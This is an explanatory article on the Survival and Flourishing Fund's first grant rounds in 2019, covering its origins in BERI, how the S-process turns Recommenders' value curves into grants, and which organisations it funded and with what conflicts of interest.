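# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first S-process grant rounds in 2019

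## From BERI to a new fund: summer 2019 and the first six grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps donors choose among charities concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. It began work in 2019 with money from one donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In the second half of that year it recommended two batches of grants, SFF-2019-Q3 and SFF-2019-Q4. SFF published its first description of the S-process (short for "Simulation Process") with the second batch. Several evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate in numbers how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and the donors, called Funders, decide how much to rely on each Recommender. SFF still uses the S-process and expects to distribute $63.64 million in its 2026 main round, about seventy times the $880,000 of the first batch.

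SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning it organises applications and evaluations while the donors make the gifts. In 2019 it also had money of its own, which it used for the first six grants.

### Tallinn, BERI and Critch

Many people know Tallinn as a co-creator of Skype and a philanthropist (Aaronson, 2022, *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*). Much of his giving concerns existential risk, the danger that some event will kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the usual examples.

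Before SFF existed, a good part of this money passed through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch created in early 2017. BERI was originally meant to support researchers on existential risk rather than make grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, gave it $14,838 of the $50,000 Critch had asked for. According to the fund's payout note, *March 2017* (2017), BERI would offer researchers administrative help, technical support and expert consultations, and because it was not part of a university, it could help several groups and move faster than a university could.

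According to Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, BERI announced a grants programme in September 2017 with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. That December Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million. In January 2018 BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches methods of clear thinking, to help it buy a permanent venue. A few weeks later it gave CFAR another $100,000 for LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt online forum about reasoning and AI.

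So "existential-risk grant-making" covered much more than research on particular dangers. A workshop venue and a discussion site bear on human extinction only indirectly, through the people they train or bring together. The circle of people involved was also small. Critch had co-founded CFAR and been a research fellow at MIRI, and has worked as a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which BERI supported from its first year.

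### The hand-off

By late August 2019 BERI had decided to stop handling Tallinn's grants to 501(c)(3) organisations (US tax-exempt charities) and leave the work to one or more separate teams or processes. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, shared the notice on 27 August. Critch would oversee the move and would probably remain an independent adviser on Tallinn's giving. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk through other bodies. BERI would still make grants to individuals as part of its research collaborations, but it had not decided whether to seek Tallinn's money for another open competition like the one it ran in autumn 2018.

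The notice gave no reason. BERI may have wanted to concentrate on the service work for which Critch had created it, since it returned to that work afterwards, though it is not known to have said so. In January 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to help BERI start new collaborations, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2020). BERI's tax return for 2022, excerpted in Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, lists free services to university research groups as its main strategy. That year BERI finished administering its last grants to individuals, closed a grants programme on existential risk and passed on what was left. The same return lists a $20,996 payment with the purpose "Survival and Flourishing".

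On paper, the new team was entirely separate from BERI, but the two overlapped in people. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and is still BERI's volunteer president. SFF's name also resembles wording in BERI's mission statement, which in the 2022 return includes improving civilisation's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". BERI later relied on SFF for funding in turn. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an encyclopaedia entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, puts that support at more than $1.6 million by July 2022.

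### About $2 million, and where it sat

SFF started with a grant of "approximately $2 million" from BERI's Organizational Grants Program, which Tallinn's donations had funded. Impala's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry in a commercial database of grant-makers, lists $2.5 million, without a year, from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that holds SFF's account. The two figures could both be correct. By the end of 2020, SFF had recommended nearly $2.9 million in grants from that account, so unless many of them fell through, BERI or someone else must have added money after the first $2 million.

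The account is a donor-advised fund. A donor gives money to a public charity, which becomes its legal owner and keeps it in a named account. The donor then recommends grants from the account, and the charity makes the payments. This spares the donor from having to set up and run a foundation. SFF's first money came from BERI, itself a tax-exempt charity, and by the end of the fourth-quarter round SFF had recommended about $1.8 million in grants from the account. Little of InfluenceWatch's criticism of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation therefore applies to SFF in 2019. The watchdog site, which is hostile to the foundation, complains that donors there get an immediate tax break while no rule sets a minimum payout.

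The arrangement restricted who could receive grants. Each entry in SFF's list of grants names an organisation and a "receiving charity", the registered body that takes the money. The two are sometimes the same, but if a project has no charitable status, an established charity hosts it and accepts the grant on its behalf. SFF later wrote this rule into its *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020), which requires applicants to have charity status or a host that has it.

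At first, the fund could not make grants to individuals. Oliver Habryka, who was helping to distribute its money, announced this restriction in September 2019. The reason given in the discussion below the announcement was that sending money to individuals is much more complicated, logistically and legally. Individuals who wanted funding therefore had to found a charity or find one willing to sponsor them. A sister body, Survival and Flourishing Projects, later took on smaller grants to individuals, as EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* records.

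### The six grants of the third quarter

SFF's homepage lists the grants it has recommended in a single table, newest first. The last six rows are the grants from SFF-2019-Q3. All six came from SFF's own account and were for general support, which means the recipients could spend the money as they saw fit.

| Organisation | Amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | $280,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism, USA |
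| LessWrong 2.0 | $260,000 | Center for Applied Rationality |
| Future of Life Institute | $130,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $110,000 | Center for Applied Rationality |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $60,000 | Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | $40,000 | University of Cambridge |

The six grants totaled $880,000. The largest went to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The two smallest went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They were the only recipients that mainly did academic-style research on catastrophes.

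LessWrong 2.0, CFAR and the Future of Life Institute, which had all received BERI grants in 2017 or early 2018, together received $500,000 of the $880,000. CFAR received the most, $370,000 or 42 per cent of the quarter's money, because it received LessWrong's grant as well as its own.

SFF's $60,000 grant to GCRI was roughly a quarter of the institute's yearly budget, which GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) puts at about $250,000. In the report, the institute thanks SFF among its supporters and says increased funding over the past year let it hire a director of communications. The report mentions a conference session still to come in 2019, so it was written before the end of that year and the thanks probably refer to the third-quarter grant. It doesn't give the amount or explain how SFF chose the institute.

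### Who chose them?

There is almost no public record of how the six organisations were chosen. SFF describes its table as a list of grants recommended "using the S-Process and the Initiative Committee"; the committee was a second route to a grant. SFF's announcement for the fourth quarter names five of the six Recommenders and outlines the procedure. No such announcement is known for the third quarter, and none of the accounts from 2019 identifies the people who picked the six organisations.

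There is some reason to think that SFF used the S-process for its third-quarter grants. In its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), SFF committed to listing all its grants on its homepage, but not to list any as S-process grants unless an S-process round had endorsed them. If SFF kept to this, the third-quarter grants should be S-process grants, since the table lists them without any remark.

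The inference is weak, however. SFF made the promise after the third quarter had ended, and the sentence above the table covers two routes without assigning any row to either. The fourth-quarter announcement describes one round, for that quarter, with Tallinn and SFF as separate Funders. It does not mention an earlier round, and the third-quarter grants have only one source of money. There was also little time between the last days of August, when BERI's plan to hand over the work became known, and the end of the quarter on 30 September. The only known call for applications from those weeks was for the fourth quarter. Several evaluators could have assessed a set of applicants over the summer, before SFF had a public presence, but there is no known account of this.

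The Initiative Committee is no better an explanation, because SFF now processes that committee's grants through a companion company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, whereas the 2019 grants came from the donor-advised fund. Critch and Tallinn may instead have chosen the recipients together, perhaps starting from organisations BERI already knew. The overlap with BERI's earlier grants is consistent with that, but also with a formal round, since evaluators from the same circle might have favoured the same organisations.

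The uncertainty about who decided matters most for the money that went to CFAR, because Critch had co-founded CFAR and was in charge of the hand-off. This is not evidence of favouritism, and BERI had funded CFAR generously before. But without the names of those who decided, an outsider cannot tell whether Critch took part. The six grants also cannot be counted as results of the S-process, since the first round that SFF is known to have run by that method is the one for which it was already inviting applications.

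### The open call

On 9 September 2019, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (Habryka, 2019) invited charities to apply to the fund's 2019-Q4 grant round. Habryka had grantmaking experience from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given BERI one of its first grants. In the spring of 2019, Habryka had published and defended that fund's decisions on $875,150 for 21 grantees. The fund's managers had made those decisions by "independent voting and consensus discussion" (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019), a more conventional method than the one SFF was about to describe.

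SFF planned to give between $1 million and $2 million to organisations working on the long-term flourishing and survival of humanity. After the third-quarter grants, only about $1.1 million of BERI's original grant can have remained, so SFF needed more money to give much above the bottom of that range. Tallinn supplied it by joining the round as a Funder in his own right. Habryka described the fund as taking over a significant part of BERI's grant-making, but qualified this with "as I understand it".

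One of the first questions to Habryka was whether academics could apply, since the form seemed designed for dedicated charities. An American university is normally a charity in law, so the rule against paying individuals did not exclude its researchers. One respondent put the chance that such an application was acceptable at 80 per cent, and Critch, when asked, said that it seemed fine. The fund had just recommended a grant to a research centre at Cambridge, with the university as the receiving charity.

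Applicants had until 4 October, less than four weeks. Three days before the deadline, the organisers posted a reminder saying they had not received many applications and encouraging more organisations to apply.

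## How the S-process turned opinions into grants, and what it was meant to achieve

The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka as Recommenders for the fourth quarter and kept the sixth anonymous. Critch, who had founded SFF, was also advising it, since SFF was a Funder alongside Tallinn. SFF did not say who made its decisions as a Funder, so it is unclear whether Critch also helped decide how much SFF should rely on each Recommender.

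According to SFF's one-paragraph explanation, Recommenders and Funders filled in a spreadsheet of marginal utility functions, which are curves showing the value of an additional dollar at each level of funding. Recommenders used these curves to rate the applicants, and Funders used them to rate the Recommenders. The spreadsheet could then calculate the grants that would result from many ways of dividing the money among the Recommenders, hence the name "Simulation Process". The Funders could still adjust the amounts at the end.

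SFF published little else about the mechanics in 2019. The announcement contains no curves, no weights and no amounts from before the Funders' adjustments. SFF mentioned "initial and final versions" of each Recommender's input documents, so Recommenders could evidently revise their numbers during the round.

### From curves to dollars

The details of the calculation come from accounts of later rounds, and the 2019 spreadsheet may have differed somewhat. By the early 2020s, a Recommender set up to three things for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and, optionally, how the curve of value per dollar bends between those points. If the curve is a straight line from *v* at the first dollar to zero at *m* dollars, the next dollar after *x* dollars is worth *v* × (1 − *x*/*m*). A Recommender who thinks a charity can use nearly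 all of its request equally well can bend the line so that the value stays high until near the end.

The later software did not let Recommenders enter a rising curve, so they could not account for projects that are worth little until they have enough money to start. If a group needs $50,000 to hire its first employee, for example, the fifth $10,000 is worth more than the first.

The software then hands out the money in small steps, $1,000 at a time in the later rounds. At each step, it uses one Recommender's curves and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender values most. The money counts towards the applicant's total on every Recommender's curves, so a grant through one Recommender makes the applicant less attractive to the others.

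Accounts differ on how the algorithm chooses which Recommender allocates money next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described an algorithm that goes through the Recommenders in succession. In another version, the algorithm uses the Funder's curves at every step. The next $1,000 goes to whichever Recommender the Funder currently values most, and that Recommender's curves then determine which applicant receives it. The 2019 announcement fits this second version somewhat better, since the Funders' own curves set the weights.

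The two descriptions can be reconciled. If a Funder draws the same falling curve for two Recommenders, each step slightly lowers the value of the next dollar through the Recommender who has just received money, so the two take turns. Recommenders therefore alternate when the Funder trusts them equally. The split is uneven if the Funder values the first dollar through each Recommender equally, but the value falls in a straight line to zero at $50,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second. Of a total of $120,000, handed out in $10,000 steps, $40,000 would then go through the first Recommender and $80,000 through the second.

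Recommenders talk to each other between entering their first and final numbers. In 2023, they voted on which topics to discuss and kept updating the simulation until the end of the final meeting.

### A worked example

In this invented example, two Recommenders, R1 and R2, have $120,000 to give to three applicants in steps of $10,000. All the curves are straight lines.

| Applicant | R1: value of first dollar | R1: value reaches zero at | R2: value of first dollar | R2: value reaches zero at |
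|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $100,000 | 0 | – |
| B | 4 | $100,000 | 6 | $60,000 |
| C | 0 | – | 8 | $80,000 |

Suppose R1 and R2 take turns allocating $10,000 at a time, and each has $60,000. R1 values successive steps for A at 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. These are all higher than the 4 that R1 gives B, so R1 puts all $60,000 into A. R2 funds C first, at 8 and then 7. C and B are then tied at 6, and after R2 funds both, they are tied again at 5, so R2 funds both again. In total, R2 gives $40,000 to C and $20,000 to B.

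A committee might instead average the two sets of curves and always fund the applicant with the highest average. A and B would both start at 5 and C at 4. B loses less from averaging because both Recommenders see some value in it.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, $60,000 each | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Averaged curves | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| $40,000 through R1, $80,000 through R2 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

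The last row shows the Funder's influence. When the Funder sends $20,000 through R2 instead of R1, A loses a third of its grant, even though nobody has changed their mind about any applicant.

Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on the scale each Recommender uses. If R2 multiplied every number by ten, averaging would give A nothing, B $50,000 and C $70,000. If the Recommenders took turns instead, the grants would stay the same, because the algorithm compares R2's numbers only with each other. A Recommender therefore cannot gain influence under that method by multiplying all their numbers by the same amount.

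### Backing one person's enthusiasm

SFF said in 2019 that it had designed the system to favour applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that every Recommender likes. It warned readers not to take the grants as the group's average opinion. In the example, the design works as intended, though the effect is moderate. A and C, each rated at zero by one Recommender, get $10,000 more apiece than they would under averaging. B, the only applicant that both Recommenders value, gets half as much as it would under averaging.

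"Excited" slightly overstates what the algorithm rewards, however. Only relative numbers count, so a Recommender who finds the whole field disappointing can direct as much money as one who is delighted with it. An applicant needs to be near the top of some Recommender's list, but nobody has to be enthusiastic about it. A Funder who notices that a Recommender is disappointed with the field can give that Recommender less weight.

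Habryka and Zhu had used a more collective method as managers in the Long-Term Future Fund's spring round. The managers scored each application from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, then discussed every application with at least one supporter. Almost every grant ended up with two or more fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. One complaint was that this method favoured applications that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was strongly excited about.

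Halfway through their month of review, the managers switched to personal budgets. Each could direct 15 per cent of the money as they chose, unless a colleague vetoed the grant. Each could also suggest uses for 45 per cent, and the managers added up these suggestions until the money ran out. The S-process extends this idea by allocating the whole budget through individual Recommenders.

The switch made little difference to the grants, adding one and removing another. This suggests that the choice of evaluators matters more than the formula, but the evidence is weak because the managers had spent weeks persuading each other before they changed the rules. Individual enthusiasm also had some influence under the old method. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation. Zhu supported grants of $30,000 each to three independent AI safety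 researchers, and in each case the reasons included promising research directions and how much Zhu learned from talking to the person.

SFF later used averaging itself. Its 2024 round included a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the equally weighted average of everyone else's (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. Three organisations, including The Future Society with $97,000, got their whole recommendation from it. They are real examples of B's difficulty, because enough human Recommenders saw some value in them to raise the average, but none put them high enough on their own list to fund them.

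### The veto and anonymity

R2's zero for A could mean that R2 is indifferent to A or thinks A is dangerous, and the algorithm gives A the money in either case. In 2019 SFF handled strong objections separately by letting any Recommender veto the group's official endorsement of a grant, which kept the grant off the public list.

SFF's veto protected Recommenders from having their names publicly attached to a grant they opposed, but did not guard against harm from the grant itself. A Funder could still give the money, whereas a veto at the Long-Term Future Fund could block a grant.

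It also made the list incomplete, and outsiders cannot measure by how much. SFF acknowledged that a veto could have kept organisations off the list even though Recommenders were excited about them and Funders decided to support them. SFF promised to show all its own grants on its homepage, but Tallinn made no such promise in the announcement, so a vetoed grant from him could have remained unknown.

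When every Recommender can veto the public listing of a grant, not using the veto looks like approval. A later group of Recommenders unanimously gave up the right for this reason, preferring a complete list. By 2023, SFF was marking controversial grants with an asterisk for each Recommender who wanted to disown them publicly. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute, which was also on the 2019-Q4 list, had two asterisks beside its $119,000 grant. Under the 2019 rule, either objector could have removed that grant from the list. The asterisks give readers more information while keeping the objectors unnamed.

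The anonymity rules let Recommenders share or publish their own input documents, as long as they concealed the identity of colleagues who had asked for anonymity and respected the applicants' privacy. SFF accepted that this might make it easier to work out another person's inputs. Five of the six Recommenders were named, so anyone who had their five sets of curves, the Funders' weights and the unadjusted results could infer a good deal about the sixth. SFF asked people not to try, saying it would be disrespectful to volunteers who had been promised anonymity.

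### Seeing the grants before paying

SFF's 2019 account of the simulations explained what they do, but not why a donor should want them. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, gave a reason in a 2026 conversation with Chen, the founder of the software incubator Surplus. He argued that rich people who want to give their money away usually have to hand it to someone else, with few ways to tell whether that person will use it well, so many rely on somebody they have known for years. His alternative is to let the donor see the applications, the Recommenders' reasoning and the resulting grants before choosing the total. Someone who had planned to give $2 million could then cut it to $200,000, or give nothing.

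In the invented example, a Funder who has allocated $60,000 through each Recommender and has another $20,000 to add would learn that R1 would give $10,000 more each to A and B, while R2 would give $10,000 more each to B and C. B gains the same amount either way, so the Funder only has to decide whether to trust R1 on A or R2 on C.

For this to work, Recommenders have to fill in their curves well beyond the amount they expect to direct. Habryka made this point too, since other people may fund a Recommender's favourites first and push the money further down the list. The numbers at the far ends of the curves are probably the least carefully considered in the spreadsheet, because they usually don't affect the grants. The preview also shows a Funder exactly which organisations would receive the next million dollars, but not what they would achieve with it.

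Habryka had a reason to present the idea favorably, because he had just started planning a new funding platform based on the same principle. Chen also warns that AI edited the published transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant. But the central claim doesn't depend on the exact wording, because it follows from the mechanism SFF described in 2019. It is unknown whether Tallinn valued the mechanism for this reason at the time.

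### When Recommenders hold back

The design's main weakness is that Recommenders can gain by understating how much they like an applicant. Suppose two Recommenders with $50,000 each both rank the same charity first until it has received $50,000 in total. If both are honest, each gives it about $25,000 and has $25,000 left for other favourites. If one pretends not to care about the charity, the other gives it the full $50,000, and the pretender has $50,000 to spend elsewhere. The charity gets the same amount either way, but in the second case the honest Recommender has nothing left for other choices.

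The trick can also fail. In the worked example, R2 might enter zero for B in the hope that R1 will pay. R1 still prefers A throughout, so B gets nothing and R2's whole $60,000 goes to C. By R2's honest numbers, this gives up two steps for B worth 6 and 5 in exchange for two for C worth 4 and 3. To make the trick work, a Recommender has to guess the others' curves fairly well. Unfortunately, the discussions that help Recommenders correct their mistakes also make such guesses easier. In later rounds, Recommenders could also watch the likely grants change while they were still editing their numbers.

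Habryka's answer is that the Funder decides last. After seeing everyone's reasoning, the Funder can look for signs that a Recommender ranked an organisation low only because they expected others to support it, and can send less money through that Recommender. This should deter crude cases, such as a Recommender praising a charity in the meetings and then rating it near zero.

Subtle dishonesty is harder to catch. A Recommender who moves a charity from first place to fourth can always give a plausible reason, and honest people often disagree about such rankings. To catch this, the Funder would have to know the applicants almost as well as the Recommenders do, and a Funder with time for that would have less need of Recommenders. In 2019 the better safeguard was probably that the participants knew each other and wanted the round to succeed. A process open to many unfamiliar donors and evaluators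 could not count on that.

### Freedom to act outside the process

In 2019, SFF also said it wanted the S-process to leave everyone free to act as they saw fit. Funders could use what they had learned from the process to make grants it had not endorsed. Recommenders and Funders could talk to each other outside the process as much as they liked.

This makes it easier for a donor to join, since taking part doesn't commit the donor to anything. It also means that a Recommender who learns something important after the numbers are final can still call Tallinn, who may change the grant.

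The S-process is hard to judge from outside because a private conversation could change a grant as much as a curve could, and only the people involved would know. SFF wrote that the published amounts "resulted from numerical inputs from both Funders and Recommenders", but those amounts also include the Funders' final adjustments, which SFF did not show separately. A large grant on the 2019-Q4 list may reflect one Recommender's high valuation, broad support or a late decision by a Funder.

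## What the fourth-quarter round of 2019 funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) endorsed 29 grants worth $2,010,000 to 20 organisations in the fourth quarter. Fourteen grants, totalling $920,000, came from SFF's own account, and 15, totalling $1,090,000, came from Jaan Tallinn. Nine organisations received money from both. The total was just above the range of $1 million to $2 million given in the open call. SFF's share would have left only about $200,000 of BERI's original grant.

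Six organisations received 60 per cent of the money.

| Organisation | Work | SFF | Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | Testing treatments that might slow ageing | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | Research on using AI to support careful reasoning | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on clear thinking | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
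| Median Group | Research on catastrophic risks and the future of AI | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | Applied mathematics, especially category theory | – | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Ways to feed people after a global catastrophe | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |

These are planned grants, and SFF warned that some might fall through for logistical reasons and that it might add others later. At least two went through as listed. Ought (2020) announced the following February that it had new donations of $150,000 from Tallinn and $100,000 from SFF.

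### How far the list reached beyond AI

About a quarter of the money, $480,000, went to organisations working mainly on AI. Besides Ought, these were AI Impacts ($100,000), which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive; Modeling Cooperation ($50,000), which models competition between AI developers; The Future Society ($50,000), a think tank on AI policy; and a 2020 academic conference on AI, ethics and society ($30,000). Including the Median Group would bring the share to about a third.

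Research on other catastrophes, or on catastrophes in general, received $240,000, split among ALLFED, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge ($70,000) and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ($30,000). Another $360,000 went to groups that train, advise or bring together people who might work on such problems. Most of this went to CFAR, and the rest to the careers adviser 80,000 Hours ($110,000) and a community centre in Berkeley for people interested in rationality and effective altruism ($50,000).

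The remaining recipients had much less in common. OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness), which teaches meditation, got $100,000. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, in the British Parliament, got $80,000. The Charter Cities Institute ($60,000) promotes new cities with their own economic rules, and the Earth Law Center ($30,000) campaigns for legal rights for nature. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, and the Laboratory for Social Minds at Carnegie Mellon University each got $20,000.

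The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, accepted Crawford's grant on his behalf. The Carnegie Mellon grant confirms that academics could apply.

Sixteen of the 20 organisations had received nothing from SFF in the third quarter. The four repeat grantees (80,000 Hours, CFAR, CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute) received a combined $410,000, a fifth of the fourth-quarter funding.

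One would expect such a varied list from a method that lets a single enthusiastic Recommender fund an applicant. A committee would probably agree on ALLFED much more readily than on meditation or the legal rights of rivers. The applicant pool may also explain some of the variety. Applications had been slow to arrive, and the round then spent slightly more than its planned maximum. Unusual projects stand a better chance under any method when there are few applicants and plenty of money. SFF did not publish the number of applicants or the names of those it turned down, so outsiders cannot separate the two explanations.

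### Two Funders, two patterns of giving

SFF supplied 46 per cent of the round's money, but its share varied between grants. It gave $150,000 to CFAR and $10,000 to ALLFED, whereas 46 per cent of each grant would have been about $92,000 and $64,000. Tallinn, the other Funder, gave CFAR a third as much as SFF did and ALLFED thirteen times as much.

Eleven organisations received money from only one Funder. SFF alone funded OAK, the Charter Cities Institute, Modeling Cooperation, the Earth Law Center and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, while Tallinn alone funded Topos, the parliamentary group, The Future Society, the Berkeley centre, Crawford and the Carnegie Mellon laboratory.

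The S-process can produce such differences without either Funder having an opinion about ALLFED or CFAR. For example, the grants would differ in roughly this way if SFF relied more on a Recommender who ranked CFAR near the top, and Tallinn relied more on one who ranked ALLFED near the top.

The same figures could have come about in other ways. In the final adjustments, Tallinn may have added to ALLFED's grant by hand, or SFF may have cut its own. They may also have agreed on a total for each organisation and then split the payment for convenience. Or the spreadsheet may have counted Tallinn's $130,000 first, which would have lowered the value it assigned to each further dollar for ALLFED from SFF. We can't tell from the published amounts which of these happened. Every grant on the list is a multiple of $10,000, which suggests either that the spreadsheet worked in steps of that size or that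 somebody rounded the results.

So it would be a mistake to read the list as a record of Tallinn's personal taste set against SFF's.

### Adding up 2019

The table on the Survival and Flourishing Fund homepage understates the fourth-quarter total. It lists the 14 grants from SFF's own account but omits Tallinn's 15, although it includes his grants from later rounds.

| | SFF's account | Tallinn | Total |
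|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | $880,000 | – | $880,000 |
| Fourth quarter | $920,000 | $1,090,000 | $2,010,000 |
| Both | $1,800,000 | $1,090,000 | $2,890,000 |

The homepage rows for 2019 therefore add up to $1.8 million, although the two rounds recommended $2.89 million. SFF's own summary seems to have the same gap. A chart from its website, which Longterm Wiki copied in February 2026, shows $2 million for 2019. That fits $1.8 million after rounding, whereas $2.89 million would round to $3 million.

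LessWrong's $260,000 grant came from the third-quarter round, though the homepage also makes it easy to place it in the wrong one. LessWrong does not appear on the fourth-quarter list, and the $200,000 for CFAR in that round was for CFAR's own general support. The timing matters because Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, was a Recommender in the fourth quarter.

### What one Recommender had written about the applicants

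SFF gave no reasons for individual grants. But Habryka, one of the six Recommenders, had spent much of 2019 explaining grants at length for another funder, and his comments on CFAR, the round's third-largest recipient, show how he thought about it.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April report, Habryka supported a $150,000 grant to CFAR. He believed its introductory workshops had done a great deal of good by spreading habits of careful argument, making some participants better at their work and drawing people into the field of existential risk. He was much less sure about CFAR's future. The founding staff and many other early employees had left, and those who remained seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, which he thought were among CFAR's best ways to have an impact. He also feared that CFAR had shifted from seeking truth towards personal productivity.

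CFAR's finances helped tip the decision. It had skipped its fundraiser the previous autumn because it was investigating its own mistakes involving a community dispute panel. Habryka thought that without a grant it might have to lay off much of its staff. He presented the $150,000 as enough to keep CFAR going until the next round, when he hoped to understand its prospects better.

By August he had made little further progress. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report he backed another $150,000 for CFAR, which a private donor eventually paid. According to CFAR's application, 27 per cent of those at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI had attended a CFAR workshop, and 16 of its graduates had gone on to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These figures show that CFAR reached the right people, but many of them might have entered the field anyway.

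Habryka's own case for funding CFAR rested on his trust in its decisions. He argued that CFAR deliberately avoided simple measures of success, so a funder had to judge its people and culture instead of checking its output against a plan. He trusted its decisions because he had learned a lot from Anna Salamon, who he expected would make many of its plans, and had made some of his own best strategic decisions at CFAR events. He conceded that this evidence would probably not persuade others. It is also hard to imagine what could have changed his mind, since CFAR had chosen not to pursue measurable results and poor ones would therefore not count for much against it.

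CFAR received $610,000 in 2019 from these grants and the two SFF rounds, excluding LessWrong's funding. Habryka took part in at least three of the four decisions.

The available reasoning for funding Ought, the second-largest recipient, comes from Matt Wage, Habryka's colleague at the Long-Term Future Fund, who explained that fund's $50,000 grant to Ought in April. Wage called the approach interesting and the team strong. He kept the grant small because Ought needed good hires more than money. He also wanted to help it find more donors, since nearly all its funding came from two sources.

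Ought worked on "factored cognition", splitting a hard question into small pieces that separate people or machines can handle. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes this as relevant to making advanced AI safe. Ought said that people need ways to check machine work that is too complex to evaluate directly. Its experiments at the time mostly used human experts in place of machines.

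SFF and Tallinn barely changed the imbalance that worried Wage. Open Philanthropy and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had given 92 per cent of the nearly $3.8 million that Ought announced in February 2020, while the $250,000 from the S-process round made up less than 7 per cent. A Recommender who supported Ought would have had to decide how much a further dollar was worth to an organisation with such large backers. It is unclear from SFF's announcement whether anyone knew the larger donations were coming.

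In an addendum to his August comments, Habryka also warned about CSER, a successful applicant. He criticised an article by the heads of CSER and its sister centre in Cambridge for blurring the difference between job losses and threats to human survival. He worried that the two centres' efforts to shape the debate on AI policy "may have net-negative consequences", though he admitted that one article did not justify such a broad conclusion and welcomed the freedom the centres gave young researchers.

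A few months later CSER received $70,000. Habryka may have changed his mind, or other Recommenders may have valued CSER enough to fund it without him. Either way, he did not use his veto to keep it off the endorsed list.

### Ties between Recommenders and recipients

Two of the five named Recommenders had ties to CFAR. Critch had co-founded it but had since left, and in his April comments Habryka listed that departure among the reasons for concern. Habryka himself was "technically an employee of CFAR", as he put it in the same comments, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong. LessWrong raised its own money and did its own hiring, and Habryka said he felt free to criticise CFAR as an organisation. He was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals there because they all worked in the same building.

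Critch was also close to both Funders. He founded SFF and, if BERI's expectation held, advised Tallinn. CFAR got three-quarters of its grant from SFF, but outsiders cannot tell whether Critch influenced that share, either as a Funder's representative or as a Recommender.

No known rule from 2019 required SFF's Recommenders to recuse themselves over conflicts of interest. The announcement covers anonymity, vetoes and private conversations in some detail but does not mention conflicts. The organisers may have had an unwritten rule, or Critch and Habryka may have chosen to leave CFAR's row blank. In a later round, Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but could not direct money to it.

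Such a rule matters more under the S-process than in a committee that needs broad agreement, because a single Recommender can fund an applicant. With six equally weighted Recommenders, each would have directed about $335,000 of the round's money before any adjustments. One person could have supplied CFAR's whole $200,000 and had about $135,000 left. Abstaining also does little harm to an applicant's chances. If Critch and Habryka had both abstained, any of the other four Recommenders could still have funded CFAR alone.

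Habryka's other fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, did have a procedure for conflicts of interest. In the online discussion of its April grants, posted with the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) report, he explained that managers with a conflict abstained from voting. A manager noted the tie in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether it was serious enough. In practice this left managers a lot of discretion. Habryka wrote the case for CFAR although he was formally employed there, and he was the main supporter of a grant to someone who lived in his group house. He disclosed both connections, so readers could discount his opinion. SFF's list included no such disclosures, and readers could not even look for the sixth Recommender's ties themselves, because that Recommender was anonymous.

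One reasonable argument for letting well-connected people judge applicants is that they already know them. This supports asking Critch and Habryka what they knew about CFAR much more strongly than it supports letting them decide how much money CFAR should get. Habryka estimated in the same Long-Term Future Fund discussion that properly checking an unfamiliar applicant took at least five extra hours, and often ten. Existential risk was a small field in 2019, so people who already knew the applicants had often worked with them, and excluding everyone with a tie would have lost much of the knowledge the round depended on.

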